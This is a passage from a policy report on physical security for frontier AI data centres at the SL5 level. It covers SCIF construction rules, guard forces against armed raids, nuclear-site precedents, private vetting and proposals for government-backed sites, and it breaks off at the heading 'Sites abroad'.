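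Version 0.1 leaves out fire and power cuts, but it is a partial overlay, so the omission does not mean that Thiergart and colleagues think these risks unimportant. They expect the complete overlay to build on the US government's existing baselines for sensitive systems, which draw on a NIST catalogue that already has controls for emergency power and fire protection. But they say that version 0.1 covers the measures with the longest lead times, and a site's electricity supply, cooling plant and fire barriers are among the hardest things to change once it is built. By their own reasoning, these belong in the first version if the standard is to protect availability.

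Borrowing from ICD 705 will not fill the gap, because its emergency rules are designed to keep secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires 24 hours of backup power for the alarm system, but this requirement does not cover the computers in the room. Every SCIF must have a plan for fire, natural disaster and civil unrest that covers the safety of the occupants, the protection of the information and, if necessary, its destruction. Where hostile action is a significant risk, the manual calls for keeping as little material on site as possible. An embassy that burns its papers before a mob breaks in has succeeded by this standard. If an AI developer wipes its weights to keep them from an attacker, the weights stay confidential, but the attacker has still deprived the developer of the model unless it has another copy.

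Some SCIF rules may make a data centre more fragile. Electricity should enter a SCIF at a single point, which leaves fewer wires for an eavesdropper to exploit, but data-centre engineers prefer separate power routes so that one severed cable does not stop the machines. SCIF walls were also never primarily meant to stop fire. In 2012 the manual's editors dropped the requirement for fire-resistant plasterboard so that builders could use other types, though ordinary building codes still apply.

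This helps explain why Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to choose their subset of ICD 705 according to the threat. They do not match rules to threats, but the broad division is easy to work out. A developer worried only about stolen weights and keys needs the entry controls, alarms and shielding, and could probably do without soundproofing in a server hall. One that also wants to protect its research ideas needs soundproofing wherever people talk. A developer worried about sabotage has to guard against people who want to break things and do not need to carry anything out. Alarms and escorts help against them, but only within the Red Zone, and a saboteur can do a great deal of damage to a data centre without entering the room where the weights are.

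### From a room to a data centre

The SCIF manual covers SCIFs that occupy a whole building, as well as prefabricated and containerised ones. But most of its rules suit places where people read, talk and type, and they are much harder to follow in a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts.

Cooling, for example, can require large openings in the building. Practically all the electricity that servers consume turns into heat, which has to leave the building. If air carried away the heat from 300 megawatts of servers and warmed by 15 degrees Celsius, the building would need about 16,500 cubic metres of air per second. At 5 metres a second, that air would need about 3,300 square metres of openings to leave, nearly half a football pitch, and the same again to enter. The SCIF manual tells builders to keep openings to a minimum and to put bars or grilles on most of those larger than 96 square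 inches, about the size of an A4 sheet. Radio waves also escape through an opening unless it has a screen designed to stop them.

Cooling with water makes the problem manageable, because about 7 cubic metres a second, warmed by 10 degrees, would remove the same heat. At 2 metres a second, this flow would fit through pipes with a total cross-section of less than 4 square metres in each direction. Metal pipes can conduct signals out of a shielded room, but the SCIF manual gives remedies, such as grounding the pipe or fitting a non-conducting section. The pumps, cooling towers and transformers could then stand outside the Red Zone, which would keep the shielded space small and let maintenance staff work without an escort. However, the construction rules apply only to the Red Zone, so they would not cover this equipment, which the servers need to run.

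The number of racks makes the Red Zone difficult to shield and maintain. If each rack draws 100 kilowatts, 300 megawatts supplies 3,000 racks, and those that process the weights all need shielded enclosures with their own protected openings for power, cooling and data. The equipment also needs repairs. Under the draft, two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and someone with that clearance must escort every visitor without it, including outside vendors. If each rack needed attention once a month, there would be about 100 visits a day. A developer could clear more of its technicians, but then more people would have unescorted access to the machines.

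Construction workers are also a security risk. Under the SCIF manual, American companies should use US citizens for construction. They may also employ permanent residents, but the accrediting official must ensure that extra precautions are taken whenever anyone who is not a US citizen takes part. The manual's suggested precautions include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. A contractor can manage these for an office conversion with a few dozen workers, but keeping them up for years on a site with thousands is harder. They also have to be in place before construction begins, because bugs are easiest to hide in an unfinished building.

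Published costs are a poor guide to the price of shielding thousands of racks. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Report* (2025) cites an old rule of thumb that physical security accounts for 1 to 1.5 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and finds that many projects now need more. For a $10 billion site, the rule would put physical security at $100 million to $150 million, but the report describes commercial data centres. Thiergart and colleagues give no costs for their construction rules.

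Adding security to an ordinary data centre may not work, although it would be cheaper. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) derives detailed security requirements from a system's overall goals and concludes that a general-purpose data centre with added controls "has limited upside". Comer works at RAND, and the conclusion is a practitioner's judgement with no measured comparison behind it. However, the draft standard also calls for designers to include the TEMPEST measures from the start as far as practicable, since it is hard to enclose a room in metal once it is full of machines.

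Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that ICD 705 is an imperfect fit for their purpose and say that SL5 may need an updated version with additional rules for AI data centres. They have not yet settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could greatly change the cost.

### What other data-centre standards cover

Commercial standards have nearly the opposite emphasis to ICD 705. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the international standard for data-centre security systems, has operators assign each space in the building to a protection class, which defines how strictly they must control access to it. An earlier edition, BSI's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures*, covers unauthorised access, fires that start inside the data centre, and other events inside or outside that would affect the level of protection. A developer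 following the earlier edition must consider fire, which the SL5 draft's construction rules do not require.

Emissions get much less attention. Both editions leave out electromagnetic compatibility, but that concerns whether devices interfere with one another, which is a different subject from TEMPEST, so the omission proves little by itself. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, provides better evidence. It compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and trains leading AI models, and finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions except for classified environments.

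The survey also found gaps that walls would not close. During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let them restart after a failure. Each checkpoint gives a thief another target, and existing standards do not adequately cover how to protect the systems that store them. The Foundation for American Innovation says the standards work well in the environments they were written for, and recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI training needs. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach. The survey warns that until that work is finished, developers must either treat their sites as traditional data centres or improvise.

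Ordinary security measures often go wrong even at sites with much weaker opponents. Operators told the Security Industry Association, a trade body, about cameras that were meant to recognise faces but were mounted 18 feet up, and about key components they found missing only after the warranty had expired. Some perimeter systems were not working when the data centre opened. Shielding faults are harder to spot than camera faults, because a badly fitted door seal can let signals out without looking any different. The SCIF manual requires an inspection before a facility opens and alarm tests every six months. A data centre aiming for SL5 would need equally strict inspections and tests over a far larger area.

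The industry has begun to consider security earlier when planning data centers. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) call for companies to involve security staff in choosing a site and to weigh its exposure to threats before buying the land. Thiergart and colleagues similarly say that layers of security around a Red Zone should influence site selection and building layout.

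The US government has begun writing its own guidance. In July 2026 NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as an initial public draft, SP 800-239, with comments open until 25 September. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST analyses the threats to AI computing systems and recommends measures such as continuous checks on users and devices, hardware that can provide evidence of its own integrity, and human approval for critical operations. It warns that training one model across several data centres exposes the traffic between them to interception, the danger that led Thiergart and colleagues to keep each weight enclave on one site.

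NIST's draft SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. It does not cover the site perimeter, the building, the technology that runs power and cooling, personnel or the supply chain, which NIST leaves to a related initiative. Wiley Rein expects that the government may write the draft into contracts once it is final, as happened with earlier NIST publications. If so, AI developers with federal customers could face binding rules on their computing systems well before there are any on the buildings that house them.

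## Guards and the problem of armed attack

A wall that delays attackers for five minutes is useful only if someone arrives to defend it within that time. RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft standard both call for people to watch the building and respond to alarms, but neither specifies how much force those people should be able to stop.

### Guarding at each level

RAND increases the guarding from level to level and gives the most detail at SL3.

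| Level | Guarding in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The ordinary guards at a cloud provider's data centre, where most copies of the weights are |
| SL2 | Guards at every data centre, entry for authorised people only, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example) and routine sweeps for hidden devices (monthly, for example) |
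| SL4 | More guarding than at SL3, by people and by digital systems, with a meticulous log of all access and no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | "Increased significant guarding", supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, and personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

A standard cloud data centre satisfies the SL2 rule. At SL3 the developer has to take over security from the building's owner, using private guards who are either its own staff or from a high-end professional service. For the top two levels, RAND's summary gives no number of guards and mentions neither firearms nor soldiers. At SL5 it calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is kept in SCIFs. American defence contractors keep such material in their own offices without soldiers at the door, so the comparison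 does not imply a military guard.

However, the omission of soldiers is weak evidence that SL5 can do without them. The RAND report covers only measures that AI companies could take themselves, not government action. Companies cannot deploy soldiers, so the list would omit them whether or not SL5 needed them.

Thiergart and colleagues do not require guards to be soldiers, but they do set a response time, taken from the SCIF rules. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if it is accessible outside them. Because the running servers in a weight enclave cannot be locked away, the five-minute rule would presumably apply.

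The draft limits how long guards can take to arrive but doesn't specify the strength of the force, so a single unarmed guard who arrived in four minutes would meet the requirement. One such guard may be enough against a spy, whose operation fails once somebody sees him, but would do little against six people with rifles.

The draft's two-person and escort rules make a fast response harder because they contain no exception for guards answering an alarm. Guards without the highest clearance would need an escort during an emergency. If the developer gave them all that clearance, a foreign intelligence service would have more people to try to recruit.

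### Armed break-in and military takeover

RAND treats an armed break-in as a variation on ordinary unauthorised entry, carried out by better-trained people who may drug the guards or use violence. It costs the attacker much more than entering covertly. It is also riskier, because the sponsor does not want its agents arrested, and investigators can often trace such highly trained people back to whoever trained them.

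In a military takeover, an attacker seizes the whole site by force. RAND thinks that only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could do this, and that they would not find it too difficult because their soldiers train for much harder targets. Soldiers who control a building can also do more complex work inside it than burglars can. But the attacker would face severe consequences and probable retaliation.

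The feasibility scores, out of 5, that RAND's experts gave these routes show how they compare with quieter ones.

| Route to the weights | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The scores are for a target with only basic defences, where a state that can bribe an employee has little reason to send gunmen. An SL5 site would have spent heavily on blocking covert routes. If its vetting, supervision and air gaps work as intended, bribery becomes harder and an armed break-in becomes relatively more attractive. A developer therefore cannot dismiss armed attack just because an easier route exists today.

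RAND's method requires a defence wherever the score is above 1, so defences against an armed break-in belong at SL4 and defences against a military takeover at SL5. The score of 1 for criminal groups is debatable. RAND's own example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where robbers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The robbers wanted hardware, which is easier to profit from than encrypted weights, but they did get into the building.

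These scores also come from people who mostly defend computers. For the later report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted no specialists whose listed fields include site protection or armed response, although three of those consulted know about human spying and three know about hardware security. Their report retains both armed routes and describes military takeover as a low-probability, high-impact scenario. At ISL5 it calls for the "highest-tier physical protection standards", a phrase that doesn't specify the size or weapons of a guard force.

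### What the raiders would need

Armed raiders who got into the room would still have to take the weights. Copying an unencrypted terabyte onto a portable drive that writes 2 GB a second would take about eight minutes, longer than the five-minute response time. The raiders could pull drives out of a rack instead, but RAND requires stored weights to be encrypted from SL2 upwards, so the data would be unreadable without the keys.

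Raiders could try to get the encryption keys from the hardware. RAND describes attackers freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen to recover the keys left in them, and opening chip packages to study the circuits. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features cover. Raiders who drove away with the hardware could give a laboratory months to defeat those features.

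The raiders could instead threaten staff. Under the draft standard, operations on weights need two authorised people, at least one with the highest clearance, and software should enforce this by splitting keys between people or requiring several approvals. A gunman who captured one authorised person would still need another. RAND's SL5 benchmark also includes personal protection, which matters because staff may be easiest to threaten at home.

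These obstacles give a developer a defence that does not depend on firepower. If raiders break through, the site can erase its keys almost instantly, making every encrypted copy there unreadable. The developer needs to decide beforehand who may order the erasure, because RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any way of recovering a lost key, and a false alarm could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

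Erasing keys does not stop attackers who want to destroy the machines, so guards have to keep them away from the servers, the cooling plant and the transformers, many of which may be outside the Red Zone. Nuclear security specialists distinguish containment, which means stopping thieves from leaving with the material, from denial, which means stopping attackers from reaching it. Containment might be enough for a developer worried only about stolen weights, but one that has adopted the draft standard's availability objective needs denial, which takes a larger force.

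### How American nuclear sites do it

Nuclear sites in the United States have had to guard against armed attack for decades. Their guards are mostly civilians working for private companies, and some are heavily armed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial power reactors, makes plant owners responsible for their own security. Its longstanding rules require at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, and more if the plant's defensive plan needs them. These responders may not have other duties that would interfere with their response. They must be able to defeat the attackers described in a fixed standard that the NRC calls the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. They may also use vehicle bombs. The number of attackers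 is secret.

The Energy Department protects more dangerous material. Its Pantex plant in Texas assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads, and its Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium. Contractors supply the guards at both sites. Such forces have special response teams and, in some places, armoured vehicles and heavy machine guns. In 2006 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California announced that it would equip its guards with vehicle-mounted Gatling guns.

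| | Commercial reactors | Energy Department weapons sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards them | Private guards, employed by the plant or a contractor | Contractors' guards with federal arrest powers |
| Attack they must withstand | Trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives and inside help | A classified threat, which the department raised after the attacks of September 2001 |
| How the government tests them | Mock assaults under NRC supervision, at least every three years | Mock assaults and inspections by the department |

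A security audit of an AI company would lack the mock assaults used to test nuclear sites. RAND calls for penetration tests of physical security at SL3 and for "red-teaming", in which specialists play the attacker, at SL4. In such tests, people usually try to get in by deceiving staff, sneaking past them or picking locks. In the mock assaults at nuclear sites, a trained team attacks with weapons that fire laser beams, and the defenders have to stop it before it reaches its targets. In exercises during the 1990s, the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the American nuclear plants.

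Even these tests can overstate how well guards would perform in a real attack. Plants know the date beforehand, partly for safety reasons, so their guards are unusually alert. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that some guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a test.

Y-12 later failed to stop much weaker intruders. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences at night, reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building, painted slogans on it and hammered the concrete. Some of the security cameras were broken, and guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. The site had enough firepower to defeat a commando team, but no one investigated in the first few minutes. An AI developer would likewise gain little from arming its guards before its alarms and cameras worked reliably.

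Private guards at Pantex protect complete nuclear warheads, so a site can have a heavily armed force without using the military. Other countries have forces of similar strength made up of public employees. In Britain, for example, an armed police force called the Civil Nuclear Constabulary protects civil nuclear sites.

Such a force would cost little by the standards of AI infrastructure. Keeping ten responders on duty around the clock takes 1,680 guard-hours a week, or 42 full-time guards, and perhaps 50 after allowing for leave and training. At $150,000 each, 50 guards would cost $7.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the price of a $10 billion data centre. A site covering hundreds of acres would need more than ten responders, but even several times as many would be affordable.

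### When guards may use force

Guards hired by an AI company would not have the powers of the guards at Pantex. In most American states, private guards have roughly the same right to use force as other citizens. They may shoot to save a life, including their own, but generally not just to stop a theft. Texas law does allow deadly force to protect property in some circumstances, such as a theft at night. But legislators wrote that rule for land and tangible goods, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to someone carrying a copy of a file.

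These limits matter more in an unarmed theft than in an armed attack. Guards under fire may shoot back in self-defence almost anywhere. If an unarmed technician runs for the gate with a drive in his pocket, a guard may chase and perhaps detain him but usually may not shoot him, even though the developer could lose as much as in an armed attack.

Federal regulations allow Energy Department guards to use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon or of dangerous quantities of weapons material, even if the intruder threatens no one. The rule does not cover AI weights.

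Federal law also limits the weapons private guards can carry. Since 1986 it has barred private buyers from acquiring newly made machine guns. In 2005 Congress let the NRC authorise them for guards at nuclear facilities despite state or federal restrictions. No regulator can do the same for an AI company, so its guards would normally carry semi-automatic weapons, while attackers could ignore firearms law and use machine guns. The law similarly limits defences against drones.

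Soldiers could bring heavier weapons, but a company has no right to military guards. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it. Arresting burglars is law enforcement, even if they are trying to steal something valuable to the whole country. Congress has permitted military help in emergencies involving nuclear material, but that exception does not cover model weights.

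The Act does not cover the National Guard while a state governor commands it, and after the attacks of September 2001 several governors posted Guard troops at nuclear plants. It also does not stop the president from using the armed forces to repel a foreign attack, because fighting an invader is national defence. In both cases an elected official decides whether to send troops and can withdraw them, so a developer cannot design a site that must meet SL5 every day around their presence.

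### Whether SL5 implies soldiers

The case for soldiers starts from RAND's score of 2 for military takeover by OC5. Under the rule for placing defences, that score means SL5 should include something that at least hinders a takeover, and private guards with rifles would not hinder an army for long. A state willing to spend $1 billion and several years on a single theft may also be willing to send commandos. RAND suggests that foreign militaries might start to attack frontier models if these become strategically important, as Russian forces attacked a nuclear plant in Ukraine.

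But RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, and it mostly had covert theft in mind. SL5 only has to stop "most" top-priority operations, so a site that could stop spies, hackers and small armed teams, but not an army, could still meet the definition.

American nuclear regulation supports a further reply, that defending a private site against a foreign state is the government's job. Under a rule adopted in 1967, a reactor's owner does not have to design it to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States". The rule followed a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where an opponent argued that the owner should have to protect the reactors against attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968. If the United States does not expect a reactor's owner to fight off a foreign military, it would be odd to expect it of a data centre's owner. A foreign assault on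 American soil would be an act of war, and the likely response from American forces is a stronger deterrent than guards at the site.

This reply works better against an invading army than against a small raid. In May 2011 American commandos flew into Pakistan, killed Osama bin Laden in a house near the country's main military academy, collected computers and hard drives, and left after about 40 minutes. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, protested but did not fight back. A rival considering a raid on the United States would expect a harsher response, but it might try to hide its involvement. RAND notes that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break into poorly protected places with almost no risk to itself. Hired criminals would probably fail against a well-guarded site on their own, but they might succeed with an insider's help.

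National defence is also too slow to prevent the loss. The authorities may recover stolen uranium before anyone builds a bomb with it, but thieves who obtain usable weights can copy them within minutes, so recovering the original drive would achieve little. Retaliation may deter later thefts, but only people already at the site can interrupt a theft in progress.

Those people need not be soldiers. The defence against a raid by a dozen attackers depends on the number of defenders, their weapons and training, and how quickly they arrive, and the guards at Pantex show that a contractor can supply all of these. States also have reasons to avoid such fights. By Israel's account, agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018 and took half a ton of documents about Iran's nuclear programme. They had studied the guards' routine and left before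 the morning shift arrived. Guards who were awake and on site all night, whether military or civilian, would have ruined that plan.

Soldiers might still deter an attacker in a way that contractors cannot, because killing them would make it harder for their government to treat the raid as a crime. But this benefit is uncertain, since killing American civilians would also provoke a severe response. Even soldiers would not guarantee a successful defence against an army. Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022 even though Ukrainian National Guard troops were defending it.

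RAND's other example of military takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar. On the day of the coup, the country's own army sent armed soldiers to break into data centres nationwide, and the soldiers held employees at gunpoint when they resisted. A military guard would not have helped, because soldiers at the site are part of the threat when it comes from the developer's own government.

The armed attack SL5 most plausibly has to withstand is one by a small, well-trained team, perhaps with inside help. Within a year or two, a developer could hire and train civilian guards to stop such a team, but giving them the same weapons and authority to shoot as guards at nuclear weapons sites would require legislation.

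## What only a government can provide

A developer can hire its own guards, but RAND expected that implementing every SL5 measure would require help from the national security community. Most of that help would come from investigators, intelligence analysts and equipment testers rather than soldiers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for companies that may have to manage without that help. They propose private substitutes for most of these services and say where they doubt the substitute is good enough.

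| What a government can provide | Private substitute in the SL5 draft | Gap that Thiergart and colleagues admit |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | The company vets its own staff, in five tiers | Private vetting may not be sufficient for SL5 |
| Warnings about foreign spies | An insider-threat team that monitors staff | Companies may need government information |
| Encryption devices certified for classified data | Two commercial devices in series, tested to a public standard | The public standard may be too weak |
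| Trusted chip suppliers | Supplier reviews and inspection of parts | The government's scheme is open only to its contractors |
| Attack tests by state agencies | The company's own tests | None stated |
| Accreditation of the site | Approval by the company's own security chief | Self-certification may give little assurance |

### Vetting the people with access

Applicants for an American security clearance fill out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Lying on the form is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with police, financial and intelligence records and interview people who know the applicant.

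Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to build their own version of the government's security-clearance process. Staff at every tier, from SenL-1 for ordinary office access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, would complete a "Private SF-86", which the company would check against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Candidates for the top two tiers and their referees would also be interviewed. The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 would have to report foreign contacts, and SenL-5 custodians would accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

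That schedule is not lax, since holders of Top Secret clearances used to go five years or more between full reinvestigations. But a company is limited in what it can find out and what it may do about it. An employer cannot search intelligence files for evidence that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. A 1988 federal law stops most private employers from using polygraph tests. An applicant rejected over family ties abroad may be able to sue for discrimination. Federal civil-rights law makes an exception for jobs under a government security programme, but a company's own tiers do not count as one. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

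Three proposed ways to involve the government are classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legislation. Classified contracts are the existing route to security clearances, because a company cannot obtain one for an employee without an agency's sponsorship. But agencies clear people for access to government secrets, and a private company's weights are not classified. A developer could therefore have a cleared team working on a defence contract while uncleared people looked after the weights of its best model.

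Nuclear power offers another model. Operators of American reactors must vet their workers, most of whom hold no clearance, and federal law gives the operators access to FBI criminal-records checks through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, cites the commission in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* as a precedent for changing employment law to suit AI companies. Nevo wants two federal security agencies to design screening for AI staff that balances security with quick hiring. This would bring company vetting closer to a government clearance but not match it, because criminal records are a small part of what a clearance investigator sees.

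Government clearances can fail too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests in that time. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) relay complaints from security professionals that the Top Secret process is too slow and ignores useful public and commercial data. They would rather use good private background-check firms, have the government certify the results, and let AI companies hire and dismiss people on that basis. Their proposal still depends on the state for legal authority.

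Clearances would also exclude many of the people who build the models. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading AI companies were born abroad, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens. Harris and Harris want to expand Limited Access Authorization, which allows some foreign nationals to see classified material. But this authorization goes no higher than Secret, which is below the level RAND uses as its model for SL5.

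### Warnings, equipment and inspection

A company can monitor its own staff, but it cannot know that a foreign service has targeted one of them, whereas an intelligence agency might. In April 2025, Harris and Harris reported that leading AI companies were not receiving regular threat updates from the government. They recommended briefings and a quick way to declassify warnings. Nevo also recommends emergency alerts and faster clearances for key industry staff, so that they can read what remains classified. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly addressed this by calling for an information-sharing centre on AI security under the Department of Homeland Security. Of all the services, warnings require the least from a company, which need not give up any control of its business. The difficulty is for the government, because a precise warning can reveal how an agency learned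 of the threat.

The gap in encryption is probably the smallest. Thiergart and colleagues require devices that meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public federal standard that covers both encryption and resistance to tampering. Government agencies and their contractors can buy "Type 1" devices, which the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates. But their rule of using two devices from different suppliers comes from an NSA programme that protects classified data with layers of commercial products. The NSA accepts this approach for government secrets in configurations it has approved, so a developer has good reason to accept it too.

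Even the government can't fully secure the supply chain. Under the draft standard, developers X-ray critical parts, analyse their materials, and test the security features of a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Harris and Harris consider inspection inadequate against a state that controls parts of the supply chain. They report that one Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of server-management chips, which keep running even when the server is off, and that some data-centre components have no supplier outside China. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the parts.

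The Defense Department accredits trusted chip suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues think its programme could help with some components. But most leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Nevo proposes that the Commerce Department trace AI components from factory to data centre, including shipping routes, and that the government consider creating a list of approved suppliers and a reserve of critical parts. These steps would make tampering harder, but no agency could guarantee that a chip from a foreign factory had not been altered.

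The draft standard offers less for testing than for any other service. It has companies test whether data can leave their networks, but lets them choose the testers and how often to test. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use software flaws that nobody else knows about, break into buildings, deceive staff, and sometimes start with a real employee's access. This raises a legal problem because the CIA's founding statute denies it any internal security role.

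In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre, which they value at $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead said that recovery would take at least six months. Harris and Harris redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But the operators also said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, which suggests that the owners had never consulted anyone with this kind of experience.

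Even good tests are of little use if nobody has to act on the results. A government official accredits a SCIF, but the SL5 draft assigns accreditation to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. If a new building failed, that person would have to report it to an employer racing commercial competitors.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four alternatives, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Its ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes.

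| Approach | Who checks | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards under a new law | Government inspectors and testers | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell AI to federal agencies | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low |

Under voluntary cooperation, developers would gain wider access to the government's penetration tests and vetting programmes, which the SL5 draft lacks. Mitch and colleagues still rate voluntary cooperation lowest for security because companies could decline to take part. They consider expertise alone insufficient, and only binding standards would be designed to protect against states. Under binding standards, the government would inspect data centres but would not own them or post guards there.

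### Two proposals for government-backed sites

In his essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against an operation that a state treats as a top priority. He thinks nobody is likely to build one without government support.

His plan has three stages. The Commerce Department's AI centre, the Defense Department and the Energy Department would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, what legal powers it needs, and whether they could convert an existing government or commercial site. The Defense or Energy Department would then set up small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. These could be used to test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive government work. The last stage is to build full-scale SL5 facilities at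 a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilots could also serve as emergency sites for a model that proves dangerous only after training. Moving it there would prevent later thefts, but a spy who copied the weights during training would still have them.

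Nevo gives the Defense Department responsibility for physical security at the full-scale sites. He does not say whether the department would post soldiers there or set the rules and hire contractors. The national laboratories on which he models the partnership rely mainly on guards employed by contractors.

Harris and Harris believe that AI far beyond human ability may arrive within years and that the United States is racing China to build it. They want physical security to make attacks difficult enough that the government can tell who was responsible and credibly threaten to retaliate. They do not expect anyone to build an impenetrable fortress. They want people who have carried out sabotage for a state to help with the design from the start, and they suggest testing defences on as little as a single chip or a group of eight before scaling up.

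They recommend undeveloped sites far from cities, for example in the middle of the country. Spies would find it harder to watch or infiltrate such places, city authorities would hold fewer documents that might leak, and fewer bystanders would die in an attack. They also recommend moving research out of city offices, where a spy can hide listening equipment among ordinary businesses. Thiergart and colleagues, however, accept city offices.

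A remote site has drawbacks that Harris and Harris partly acknowledge. Some researchers would refuse to move, though Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best see the work as a calling and would go. Everyone they asked agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it even at a remote site. Police and military reinforcements would also usually have farther to travel, so the site's own guards would have to hold out longer.

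The two proposals also differ on existing buildings. Nevo wants officials to assess them, whereas Harris and Harris report that several teams studying conversion had tentatively concluded that it was not possible. One reason is that shielding against signal leaks requires space between the servers and the walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus.

Neither plan would have the armed forces run the whole project. Harris and Harris would put the Energy Department in charge but limit it to supervision, because most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run fast-moving AI research day to day. Contractors with security clearances would staff the site, and professional security firms would control entry.

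### Land for power and land for protection

Since 2025 the US government has offered federal land for AI data centres, mainly because the land has space and access to electricity. When the Energy Department listed candidate sites in April 2025, it stressed their existing energy infrastructure and faster permits for new power plants. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered to lease companies about 3,100 acres on five bases.

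A fence around a military base or nuclear site may keep casual intruders away from a tenant's building. But the guards at Oak Ridge are there to protect nuclear material, and a lease elsewhere on the reservation does not by itself make them responsible for a company's servers, give its staff security clearances or shield its racks. An AI company could rent land on an Air Force base and still run a data centre there that reaches only SL2.

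In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres and to require, among other terms, that tenants follow standards for protecting facilities and model weights. President Trump revoked the order in July and issued his own, which focused on faster permits and wider access to federal land. In an earlier order on nuclear power, Trump had told the Energy Department to start designating AI data centres at its sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. That label comes from electricity law and concerns protection of the power supply, not military defense.

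The AI Action Plan comes closer to choosing sites for protection. It calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use that can withstand the most capable state attackers, which is close to RAND's description of OC5. However, these centres would hold models that handle government secrets, and the plan does not require companies to train their commercial models there. NIST's draft SP 800-239 starts on technical standards but does not cover buildings.

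Congress also directed the Defense Department, in the defence authorisation act of December 2025, to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. This resembles the authorisation model of Mitch and colleagues and has the same limit, since a company can avoid the rules by not selling to the department. A separate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the NSA study how the government might build advanced AI in its own highly secure environment.

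### Sites abroad

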